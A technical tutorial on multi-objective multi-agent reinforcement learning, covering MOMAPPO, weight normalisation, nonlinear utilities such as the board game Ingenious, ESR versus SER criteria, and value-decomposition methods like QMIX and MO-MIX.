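MAPPO is a multi-agent form of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains two neural networks. The policy network turns an agent's observation into a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the return that should follow. After collecting a batch of experience, PPO calculates each action's advantage, $\hat{A}$, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic estimated. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely, and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

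A big change on the strength of one batch can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore maximises the batch average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. As *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, the ratio is 1 when the policy has not changed, and clipping limits how far one update can move it. Felten and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well, PPO gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.6 in that update.

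With several agents, each policy still uses only its own agent's observations, but the critic can use information from all of them. The critic is needed only during training, so the trained agents can act without it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) showed that this simple extension of PPO, called MAPPO, competes with more specialised algorithms. On most StarCraft maps, MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX from the same amount of experience. On one hard map, with six units against eight, its median win rate was 88%, compared with 9% for QMIX. A version whose critic saw only local observations came close on most maps, so the shared critic mattered less than one might expect.

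MAPPO is therefore a reasonable choice for step 4. But its critic estimates the weighted return, a single number that is valid for only one weighting. When MOMAPPO moves to the next weight vector, it starts with new networks, and the agents have to relearn how to walk, fly or collect items.

### Twenty teams of walkers

Felten and colleagues tested MOMAPPO on the walkers that carry a package, with progress and steadiness as the objectives. They used 20 evenly spaced weight vectors, trained each team for 500,000 steps and repeated this with ten random seeds. Each repetition took 10 million training steps, and all ten took 100 million. They plotted the Pareto front for the repetition with the largest hypervolume, and it contained four teams.

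Four out of 20 is a low yield, and it would be hard to explain if training were perfect. A vector that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights can't be dominated, because the dominating vector would have a higher sum. Every weight vector without a zero should therefore produce an undominated team. Many of the weightings may favour nearly the same way of walking, so that noise in step 5 decides which of several similar teams survives. Or 500,000 steps may be too few for some weightings. Felten and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations, which matters to anyone with a fixed budget, because fewer weight vectors would be enough if the teams are near-duplicates, but each team needs more steps if training stopped too early.

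Felten and colleagues note that all their indicators improved during training, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. When a program stores every undominated team it finds, the hypervolume and expected utility of the stored set cannot fall, however poor the new teams are. The experiment also doesn't compare the algorithm with any other on the same task, so it shows that the loop works but not whether it works well.

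The number of teams to train grows quickly with the number of objectives. Twenty evenly spaced weight vectors cover two objectives in steps of 1/19. The same spacing takes 210 vectors for three objectives and 1,540 for four. At 500,000 training steps per team, four objectives would take 770 million steps. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* applied MOMAPPO to climate policy with 100 randomly sampled weight vectors. Felten and colleagues suggest reducing the training by starting a new team from what an earlier one learned, or by training a single network that takes the weights as an input.

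### Weights on normalised rewards

Step 2 makes it easier to spread the weights sensibly, but it also changes their meaning, because dividing objective $j$ by $\sigma_j$ turns a weight of $w_j$ into $w_j/\sigma_j$ on the original reward. Scaled to sum to one, the original weights are

$$\tilde{w}_j = \frac{w_j/\sigma_j}{\sum_k w_k/\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose the divisors have settled at 4 for progress and 0.25 for steadiness. The table shows the effect of these divisors on some of the 20 evenly spaced weightings.

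| Weight on normalised progress | Equivalent weight on original progress |
|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

A user who weights the original objectives equally needs a team trained with a weight of about 0.94 on progress. Measured on the original objectives, 18 of the 20 teams have a weight on progress below one half, and none has a weight between 0.53 and 1. The set may therefore lack the team that a user with a weight of 0.75 would want.

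The divisors in the Farama Foundation's code change during training, and each team gets its own because MOMAPPO's pseudocode puts the normalisation step inside the loop. Nobody can therefore calculate the effective trade-off beforehand. In the walker environment, for example, a fall puts -100 in both entries. While the walkers are still falling often, the falls will tend to dominate both divisors and pull them together, and the divisors can move apart as falls become rare. If the divisors were constant, every original weighting would correspond to some normalised one, so a fine enough grid would find the same teams as it would without normalisation. Users would also choose correctly among the finished teams, because step 5 measures them in the original units.

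This may be tolerable for exploring a Pareto front. But a user who knows the weights and wants one team would do better to divide each objective by a fixed constant or leave it unscaled.

### Teams that no weighting selects

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to three places. One has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and the third has some of each. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. Suppose the value vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and let $w$ be the weight on the first mineral. Like the (4, 4) policy in the earlier example of a coverage set, the mixed site is undominated, but no weighting selects it. Its score is always 4, while the better of the other two scores, $10w$ and $10(1-w)$,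 is always at least 5. Raising the number of weight vectors from 20 to 20,000 would therefore not help. MOMAPPO could return (4, 4) only by accident, if a training run failed to find the better-scoring policy and step 6 then kept the result.

If the mixed site gave (6, 6) instead, it would be best for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and MOMAPPO would find it with four of its 20 evenly spaced weightings. If it gave (5.1, 5.1), it would be best only for $w$ between 0.49 and 0.51. The nearest weights on the grid are 0.474 and 0.526, so MOMAPPO would miss it even though some users with linear utility would prefer it.

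MOMAland's *Learning algorithms* page now lists MOMAPPO with optimistic linear support (OLS), which fixes the (5.1, 5.1) case by training each new team at the weights where it could improve most on the stored teams. After finding (10, 0) and (0, 10), OLS tries $w = 0.5$, where both score 5. Plotted against $w$, the best stored score forms a V with its lowest point there. A new team's score is a straight line, so it rises furthest above the V at that corner. If training there finds nothing better than 5, no user with linear utility can gain from another team, and the search can stop. With more teams, the V becomes a chain of segments, and the same reasoning applies at each corner. The guarantee depends on each training run finding the best team for its weights, which MAPPO can't ensure.

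OLS does not help find (4, 4). An owner who judges by averages (the SER criterion) can again replace it with a coin toss between the single-mineral sites, which gives an expected (5, 5). This does not work for an owner who needs some of each mineral in every run. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) presents strategies for finding the user's favourite among such mixtures of the policies that can be found with linear weights.

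Rădulescu and colleagues report that the coin should be tossed once, before the run, because switching policies midway tends to produce erratic behaviour. If each agent tosses its own coin, the team can also lose more than it gains from the mixture. Suppose two agents toss separate coins and get (0, 0) whenever they follow different policies. They match half the time, so their average falls to (2.5, 2.5), which is worse than (4, 4) on both objectives. With three agents it falls to (1.25, 1.25). Agents that can't communicate during a run can avoid this by agreeing on a list of random numbers beforehand.

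### Merging the agents instead of the objectives

MOMAPPO reduces the problem to a single objective with several agents. The library's centralising wrapper instead merges the agents into one and keeps the reward as a vector. Felten and colleagues used this wrapper to run two single-agent multi-objective algorithms on ItemGathering, with two agents, three colours of item and an 8 by 8 grid.

GPI-LS assumes linear utility. It stores policies learned for several weight vectors and, given a new one, picks the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. In Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), a single network takes the current state, a target return vector and the number of steps left, and learns to predict the action that led to such a return in past runs. The user specifies the return vector they want instead of a weighting. PCN needs a deterministic environment, since otherwise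 it might learn to associate an action with a return that came from luck.

Over five seeds, with 150,000 steps each, the two methods reached similar hypervolume and expected utility, and PCN found one more solution on average. That fits the theory, because PCN can return a compromise like (4, 4), which adds nothing to the expected utility of users with linear utility functions. Felten and colleagues don't report whether the extra solutions were such compromises, and a difference of one is too small to assume they were.

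The test had only two agents, and centralisation takes little computation with so few. If each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions, the merged agent has $k^n$ joint actions. Each agent in ItemGathering can move in four directions or stay put, so $k = 5$.

| Agents | Joint actions | Outputs of separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |

GPI-LS used hidden layers of 256 units. With ten agents and three colours, a network of that width with one output for each pair of joint action and objective would need 7.5 billion parameters in its last layer. The wrapper can also represent a joint action as a list with one entry per agent, which avoids such a large output layer. But an algorithm that picks the best joint action must still search the same number of combinations.

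Centralisation also requires every agent's observations to reach the controller at every step, during use as well as training, while MAPPO's agents can act on their own. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that centralisation can still be workable in problems where each agent directly affects only a few others. In GemMining, for instance, each village can reach two to four mines by default, so an algorithm can calculate each mine's output separately and add the results, without listing every combination of journeys. An algorithm has much less structure to exploit in a swarm where each drone's reward depends on its distance to all the others.

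### Is a scalar reward enough?

Every team that MOMAPPO trains learns from a scalar reward, so a user could choose the weights first and train one team instead of 20.

This is a practical version of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, quoted by Roijers and colleagues, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues (2021) propose that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence could arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. They define reward as scalar and point out that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They treat other agents as part of each agent's environment.

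In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that linear weights miss some of the best compromises, as they miss (4, 4), and that some preferences can't be expressed as a scalar. Their example is a lexicographic preference, where even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. They also argue that a learner with vector rewards can adapt when its user's priorities change, and that vectors are more general, since a scalar is a vector of length one. They grant that scalar reward may be enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge.

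The two papers partly address different questions. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from Sutton's. They ask which abilities would emerge from pursuing some reward, whereas a person choosing among teams of walkers needs to know whether one reward captures what the user wants. Even if Silver and colleagues are right about intelligence, their hypothesis doesn't determine the weights.

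A scalar reward is enough when the utility is linear and its weights are known and fixed. The weighted rewards then sum over time to the weighted sum of the returns, and one training run replaces 20. Vector rewards may still help with diagnosis or estimation, but in principle they would not give any user a better team.

A known nonlinear utility is harder to handle. A user who cares about each run could give the agents the utility as a single scalar reward at the end. But the agents must then keep track of what they have collected so far, and Roijers and colleagues warn that the larger state space can make the problem intractable. Lexicographic preferences are less of an obstacle than Vamplew and colleagues suggest, because with finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety produces the same ranking.

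A scalar reward for single runs can't represent the preferences of some users who judge by averages. Suppose a mine owner's utility is the smaller of the two average yields. The coin toss between the single-mineral sites then has utility 5, and each site alone has utility 0. Under any scalar reward, if runs at the two sites have average rewards $a$ and $b$, the coin toss has average reward $(a+b)/2$, which can't exceed both $a$ and $b$. No such reward can therefore rank the coin toss above both sites, as the owner does. Treating a whole year of mining as one run and giving the reward at the end could avoid this problem, but feedback once a year is a very poor training signal.

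The case for vector rewards is strongest when the weights are missing, which Roijers and colleagues say can happen in two ways. In their unknown-weights scenario, a public transport system trades commuting time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning every morning may be infeasible, but choosing from a prepared set of policies takes only a few multiplications. Agents with scalar rewards could instead observe the day's price and learn to respond to it, but they would lose information that a vector preserves. A reward vector of (3, 1) lets them calculate what the step would have been worth at any price, whereas a scalar reward of 2 gives only its worth that day.

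In the decision-support scenario, nobody can state the weights. It may be hard to weigh a faster train line against the beautiful view it might spoil, or a committee's members may disagree. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical ones. A committee that can't say how many degrees of tilt a metre of progress is worth could still watch four teams of walkers and pick one. Vamplew and colleagues add that if the choice turns out badly, an overseer can switch to another stored policy without retraining. They present this as a safety advantage but admit that it would not guarantee control over a system more intelligent than its overseers.

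Sometimes a user can state a requirement but not a weight. *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026) handles this with two agents. One performs the task and learns from a reward whose weights stay fixed during each phase of training. After each phase, the other looks at the resulting costs and whether the system met its limit on rejections, then sets the weights for the next phase. A scalar reward is enough for the first agent but not for the second, because a single score wouldn't show whether the limit had been met.

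Vamplew and colleagues claim that vector methods are the general case, which is true of the problem but less clearly true of the algorithms. MOMAPPO turns a scalar learner into a multi-objective one with little more than a loop over weightings. That may be enough for users with linear utility functions, two objectives and plenty of computing time.

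## Nonlinear utility over many steps: the board game Ingenious

The weighted sums in MOMAPPO suit users with linear utility, but no weighted sum can express the goal of the board game Ingenious, where a player's result is their lowest colour score. A player with 5 red, 2 green and 9 blue points, for example, has a result of 2. MOMAland includes a version for two to six players, MO-Ingenious. Players take turns placing tiles on a board of hexagons. Each tile has two coloured symbols, and a player scores in a colour by forming lines of matching symbols that start from the new tile. The player then draws a random replacement tile. When the board is full, the player with the highest result wins.

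Each colour is an objective, with six by default. Felten and colleagues explain that the environment returns only the vector of points and leaves the utility function to the user. The original rules correspond to $u(\mathbf{v}) = \min_j v_j$, which a weighted sum approximates poorly. In a three-colour example with points listed as (red, green, blue), equal weights rank (5, 2, 9) above (5, 5, 5), although the original rules score them 2 and 5. Extra weight on green would correct this case, but it would also lead the player to collect green when red or blue is lowest.

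### Why utility can't be applied move by move

When the utility function is nonlinear, applying it to each reward vector and adding up the results generally gives a different value from applying it to the sum of the vectors. Suppose a player in a two-colour game scores a red point and then a green one.

| | Vector | Lowest entry |
|---|---|---|
| First move | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second move | (0, 1) | 0 |
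| Both moves together | (1, 1) | 1 |

The two moves have a utility of 0 each but 1 together. With six colours, the shortcut fails completely. A tile has only two symbols, so a move scores in at most two colours and leaves at least four entries at zero. Every move therefore has a utility of 0, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call this criterion "returns of scalarised rewards". They point out that it is the right one when the benefit or harm arises within a single step. In their example, three employees share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, with limits of about 25 units a day and about 400 a month. An algorithm that applied the utility function to each day's doses tended to keep employees on the tasks that matched their skills. The most skilled employee, on the most toxic task, would then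 receive about 17.5 units a day, which is within the daily limit but adds up to about 525 over a 30-day month, exceeding the monthly limit.

The shortcut's failure also affects how agents plan. Many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which for a single reward $r$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The equation leaves out past rewards. With a scalar return, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so they can't change which one is best, but under the lowest-score rule they can. After (1, 0), for example, only a green point raises the lowest score, whereas after (0, 1) only a red point does. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains more generally that the Bellman equation requires additive returns, and that returns are no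 longer additive under a nonlinear utility function.

The reward vectors still add up, so a critic with one output per objective can evaluate a fixed policy in the usual way. However, an agent can no longer choose the best action by looking only at future rewards.

### Adding past rewards to the state

Under ESR, where the user cares about the utility of each game, the standard repair is to let the agent remember what it has collected. Let $\mathbf{g}_t = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_k$ be the reward vector accumulated before step $t$. The pair $(s_t, \mathbf{g}_t)$ is called the augmented state. In it, the agent chooses the action that maximises

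$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(\mathbf{g}_t + \gamma^t\,\mathbf{G}^{+}_t) \,\big|\, s_t, \mathbf{g}_t, a_t\big],$$

where $\mathbf{G}^{+}_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards. The utility function now applies to past and future rewards together.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two steps. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever it does, and always reaches the same state. It then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The table shows the lowest total in each case.

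| First reward | Agent chooses (4, 0) | Agent chooses (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |

An agent that remembers the first reward can always get 4, while one that sees only the current state gets 2 on average, even if it chooses at random. Under SER, a random choice would be enough, because the average total would be (4, 4).

*AETDICE* (2026) shows how to turn the augmented problem into an ordinary single-objective one. Each action's reward becomes the change in utility that it causes:

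$$\tilde{r}_t = u(\mathbf{g}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{g}_t).$$

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the final total, provided that $u(\mathbf{0}) = 0$. For a player with scores of (5, 2, 9), four green points raise the lowest score from 2 to 5 and bring a reward of 3, while four blue points leave the lowest score at 2 and bring no reward. The Bellman equation holds again for these rewards, so standard algorithms can use them. If the utility function is linear, the change in utility doesn't depend on $\mathbf{g}_t$, so the agent doesn't need the extra memory.

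Adding the expected future vector to the accumulated one and taking the minimum can overestimate the expected utility. Suppose a player has (0, 0) and the rest of the game will bring (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The expected total is (2, 2), which has a minimum of 2, but the minimum of the actual total is always 0. An algorithm must therefore either estimate the expected utility directly or learn the distribution of future returns. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues draw on work about return distributions to build a value-based algorithm for ESR. Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), an older method, adjusts the probability of each action after the episode ends, according to the utility of the whole return.

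### What the extra memory costs

The most obvious drawback is a larger state space. The same tiles on the Ingenious board can score differently if the players place them in another order, so the board alone does not determine the scores. If each of the six colour scores can be anything from 0 to 18, each board position could have up to about 47 million score vectors. A neural network must learn how the best move depends on the scores, though it doesn't have to store every vector.

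*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) studied the geometric mean of the total rewards, another utility function that favours balance. It showed that finding even an approximately optimal policy for the expected value of this function is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to write out as tables. An adapted form of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, still beat linear weights in the paper's experiments. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) later gave a method for ESR with a provable approximation guarantee.

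An agent's policy needs only the current state if the environment is fully deterministic or gives rewards only at the end, because the agent then reaches a given state with the same accumulated reward every time. A value-based algorithm may still use the accumulated reward to select actions. This simplification does not apply to Ingenious, because players draw their tiles at random.

Vamplew and Foale identify a drawback of augmented states that earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards after training, but an agent with an augmented state must keep receiving them to update its memory. Rewards are easy to provide in a board game, where the score is part of play, but harder to provide for a robot that learned to fold clothes in a laboratory, where motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras measured its success.

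The robot could use a learned model to predict the missing rewards, but its predictions can leave out information the agent needs. In the two-step example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), whichever vector the agent received. The agent would be guessing again and would get 2 on average. Vamplew and Foale then add a safe route that always gives a total of (3, 3). An agent that sees its real rewards should ignore this route because it can get 4, but an agent with only predicted rewards should take it. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the predicted rewards from the start if the real ones will be missing later.

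### Whose scores each player needs

With several agents, it matters whose past rewards each agent can see. MO-Ingenious can give team or individual rewards, and it can hide or reveal the other players' tiles. With team reward, the agents share all points, so the past reward that matters is the team's total.

An agent's own score can be a misleading guide to the team's total. Suppose an agent has scored (4, 0) in red and green and can now add either four red or four green points. If its teammate has scored nothing, green is better because it gives the team (4, 4) instead of (8, 0). For the same agent score, red is better if the teammate has scored (0, 8), because it gives the team (8, 8) instead of (4, 12).

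*Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for teams that share one utility function. The goal is for each run to be fair to every objective. For example, a group of power plants should supply every district every day, not just on average. In the paper's one-step example, two agents can always get (5, 5), or use a shared coin toss to choose between (11, 0) and (0, 11). If the utility function is the product of the two entries, the coin toss scores higher under SER, 30.25 to 25, but like the earlier coin tosses it fails under ESR, where it scores 0.

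Their algorithm, Dec-EUPG, runs EUPG separately for each agent. The policy of agent $i$ depends on its own observation history $h^i_t$ and the team's accumulated return $\mathbf{g}_t$. After an episode, the agent updates its policy parameters $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,\gamma^t\,u(\mathbf{g}_t + \gamma^t\mathbf{G}^{+}_t)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \ln \pi_{\theta_i}(a^i_t \mid h^i_t, \mathbf{g}_t),$$

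where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update makes an action more likely in proportion to the utility of the whole team return. The difficulty comes after training, when an agent acting on its own observations may not know the team's total. In a second version, each agent therefore tracks its own accumulated return and communicates with the others to approximate the total. Chouaki and colleagues tested their methods on a resource distribution task and on MOMAland's walkers. The second version came close to the first without using any global information during execution.

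Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, studied a task where agents deliver supplies to different types of household. Surprisingly, agents that knew only their own accumulated returns were as fair as agents that knew the team's, and more efficient. Perhaps they could infer enough about the team's returns from their own deliveries, and the simpler input made learning easier. The method requires a way to divide the team reward into individual contributions, which is not available in every problem.

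With individual rewards, an opponent's scores also help a player predict the opponent's next move. A player whose lowest colour is green will probably look for green points, so anyone who can see that score can try to block the move. The board and one's own scores are not enough to make such predictions. Remembering both players' scores in a two-player game raises the number of score combinations from 47 million to about 2.2 quadrillion (again for scores from 0 to 18).

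Winning also depends on opponents' scores. A player whose lowest score is 6 against an opponent's 5 near the end may do better by blocking the opponent than by raising the 6. Maximising one's own lowest score therefore only approximates the original goal, which can't be expressed exactly by a utility function of one player's vector. MOMAland doesn't yet offer a baseline for even this approximate goal with competing players, because all its algorithms for individual utilities assume that those utilities are linear.

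### When only the average counts

Under SER, remembering the current episode is not enough, because the right choice can depend on what happens in episodes that never reach the current state.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, studied this with a small single-agent problem called Space Traders. A ship must travel from planet A to planet B and back. For each leg, it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The reward vector has one entry for a safe return and another for time. The user wants an average success rate of at least 88% and, subject to that, the shortest average time. Five of the nine deterministic policies are:

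| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The best deterministic policy is to go out directly and return indirectly. But at planet B, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the requirement, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses it. If the agent also took the direct route out, the overall success rate would be only 81%, because 10% of the ships would never reach B. The agent's memory doesn't help, since every ship that reaches B has a success score of 0 so far, whichever route it took. With the direct route home fixed, only the indirect route out is acceptable, so the agent ends up with the slower policy at 19.9.

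Ding and colleagues ran each of four methods 20 times, with 20,000 episodes per run. They repeated the experiments with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero, so that random outcomes late in training would have less effect. The table shows how many of the 20 runs ended with the best deterministic policy.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
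| Q-learning with a penalty for failure | 10 | 20 |
| MOSS, which tracks results across episodes | 15 | 20 |
| Choosing a complete policy in advance | 14 | 20 |

With a decaying learning rate, standard Q-learning chose the same wrong policy in all 20 runs. More accurate estimates therefore didn't solve the problem, and Q-learning's one success with a constant learning rate was probably luck.

The penalty for failure works by giving the agent at B some information about the ships that didn't arrive. The accumulated reward in this algorithm is the expected reward of the actions so far, so after the direct outward route it is now -0.1 instead of 0. This solution is fragile, because when Ding and colleagues added an intermediate state that delayed the failure, the accumulated reward at B returned to 0 and none of the 20 runs found the best policy.

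MOSS addresses the cause more directly. For each state, it estimates how often episodes reach that state and what the average return is when they don't. It then combines these figures into an estimate for all episodes. But it gathers them while the agent is still exploring, so they don't describe the policy the agent would eventually follow. In a variant with the time costs of the two legs swapped, the best policy is to go out indirectly and return directly. MOSS never found this policy, and with a falling learning rate it chose the answer from the original version in all 20 runs.

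Choosing a complete policy at the start removes the local decision at B. It is also impractical for larger problems, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions in each state, there are nine policies for two states and about 3.5 billion for 20.

The results for complete policies also show the effect of noise alone, since no local decisions were involved. With a constant learning rate, six of the 20 runs ended with the wrong policy. The best policy's success rate is only two percentage points above the threshold. At the study's learning rate of 0.01, a running average of outcomes that succeed 90% of the time has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so it will often fall below the threshold by chance. In one run, a few lucky successes made the policy of flying directly both ways look acceptable. With a threshold,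 a small error can lead the agent to an option that the user would reject, whereas under a linear utility function it can only lead to one of nearly equal value.

The study covers one small environment and one utility function, and it considers only deterministic policies. A randomised policy can meet the 88% requirement with an average time of 11.2 instead of 14.5 if the ship teleports to B in 80% of episodes, takes the indirect route there in the other 20%, and always returns indirectly. Ding and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods for future work because these adjust the policy as a whole instead of making separate greedy choices in each state. They note that such methods usually produce randomised policies, which are unacceptable in some applications.

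Mertens and colleagues used a method of this kind for SER in their toxicity example, a variant of PPO that applies the utility function to the critic's estimate of the average return vector. It learned to rotate the two more experienced employees and keep them below the monthly limit, while the least experienced one took on much of the toxic work. The utility function adds up the three employees' scores, so protecting two of them well can be worth more than protecting all three poorly. The experiment used only three random seeds, and Mertens and colleagues present it as an illustration, but it shows that an algorithm can handle SER and still produce an unfair policy if the utility function allows one.

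## One value per objective in a cooperative team: MO-MIX

MO-MIX trains one team for all weightings, rather than a separate team for each as MOMAPPO does. Each agent's network takes the weight vector and the agent's observations as input and estimates a separate value for each objective. Hu, Luo and colleagues (*MO-MIX*, 2023) designed it for agents that share a team reward and a linear utility function. They built it on QMIX, the single-objective algorithm that did well in some of MOSMAC's short scenarios.

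### Dividing a team's value among the agents

With a team reward, an agent can't tell how much its own action contributed. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) give the example of two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. The team scores less often when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting. Sunehag and colleagues found such "lazy agents" in experiments where one central learner controlled two agents. Agents that learn independently have a different problem, because their rewards also depend on teammates' actions that they may not see.

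In a value-decomposition network (VDN), each agent $i$ uses its own observation history $\tau_i$ to calculate a score $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$ for each of its actions. The estimated value of a joint action is the sum of the agents' scores:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, a_i).$$

During training, the algorithm compares only this sum with what the team receives and adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the error, so nobody has to specify each agent's share. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest score. Each agent's action affects only one term, so these separate choices also maximise the sum, without a search through all the joint actions.

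The name for this property is individual-global max, and *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it formally: combining each agent's best action gives the best joint action. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, noticed that a sum is stricter than the property requires. QMIX uses a mixing network instead, whose output never falls when an agent's score rises:

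$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

An agent that picks its highest score therefore never lowers the team's estimated value, whatever the others do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this as an equation in which the maximum of the mixture equals the mixture of the agents' maxima. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the mixing network's coefficients non-negative. A second network, called a hypernetwork, calculates these coefficients from the full state of the environment, so the weight of an agent's score can vary with the situation. After training, the agents need neither network.

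Rashid and colleagues show the difference with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. In one, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do. The other appears below, with VDN's learned estimates in brackets.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 (-1.87) | 1 (2.31) |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 (2.33) | 8 (6.51) |

No sum of one score per agent can match these payoffs. VDN's closest fit estimates the best outcome at 6.51 instead of 8, so agent 1 chooses the safe table and the team gets 7. With QMIX, which learns the payoffs almost exactly, the team gets 8.

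QMIX still can't represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The two commuters are such a case if one employer pays for both and puts a weight of 0.7 on cost. The outcome is then worth -20 to the employer if both go by taxi, -25 if both go by train, and -29.5 if they split. Each commuter should do whatever the other does, so no single ranking of one commuter's options is right for both of the other's choices.

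### A network that takes the weights as an input

In MO-MIX, each agent's network outputs a vector $\mathbf{Q}_i(\tau_i, a, \mathbf{w})$ for every action $a$, with one entry per objective. The agent then chooses

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}_i(\tau_i, a, \mathbf{w}).$$

The weights appear twice in this rule. Outside the network, they turn each vector into a number. They must also be an input to the network, because the value of an action depends on what the team does next, which depends on the weights. Suppose an action leads to a state from which the team can earn either (8, 1) or (1, 8). The team should expect (8, 1) if it puts most weight on the first objective and (1, 8) if it puts most weight on the second. Without the weights as input, the network could only learn a blend of the two.

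Hu and colleagues took this idea from single-agent research, where Abels and colleagues used one network for all weightings in 2019. Two weights can easily have too little effect on the network's output when the input also includes a much longer list of observations, so MO-MIX repeats the two-entry weight vector seven times. Because each agent sees only part of the environment at any moment, the network also has a recurrent layer, which carries information from earlier steps.

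A user can change the weights without retraining. The public transport system with a daily price for pollution credits could use new weights each morning.

### Mixing and learning with vectors

The mixing network has a separate track for each objective. If $Q_{i,j}$ is agent $i$'s value for objective $j$, the team's estimated value vector is

$$\mathbf{Q}_{\text{tot}} = \big[\,f_1(Q_{1,1}, \dots, Q_{n,1}),\; \dots,\; f_d(Q_{1,d}, \dots, Q_{n,d})\,\big],$$

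where each track $f_j$ is a small QMIX-style network with non-negative coefficients. Hypernetworks calculate the coefficients of every track from the full state.

MO-MIX stores past steps in a memory and learns from random samples of them. Each stored step contains the whole reward vector, so the algorithm can reuse it for any weighting. A clumsy attempt to be fast may turn out to be a good example of saving energy. For a sampled step with reward vector $\mathbf{r}$, the network's estimate should move towards the target

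$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}_{\text{tot}}(\tau', \mathbf{a}^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (\mathbf{a}^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a},\, \mathbf{w}' \in W} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}_{\text{tot}}(\tau', \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{w}'),$$

where $\tau'$ contains the agents' histories at the next step and $W$ is a handful of other weight vectors drawn at random. The search over $W$ comes from the single-agent method in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), by Yang, Sun and Narasimhan. It lets the network use a good policy that it found while training for different weights.

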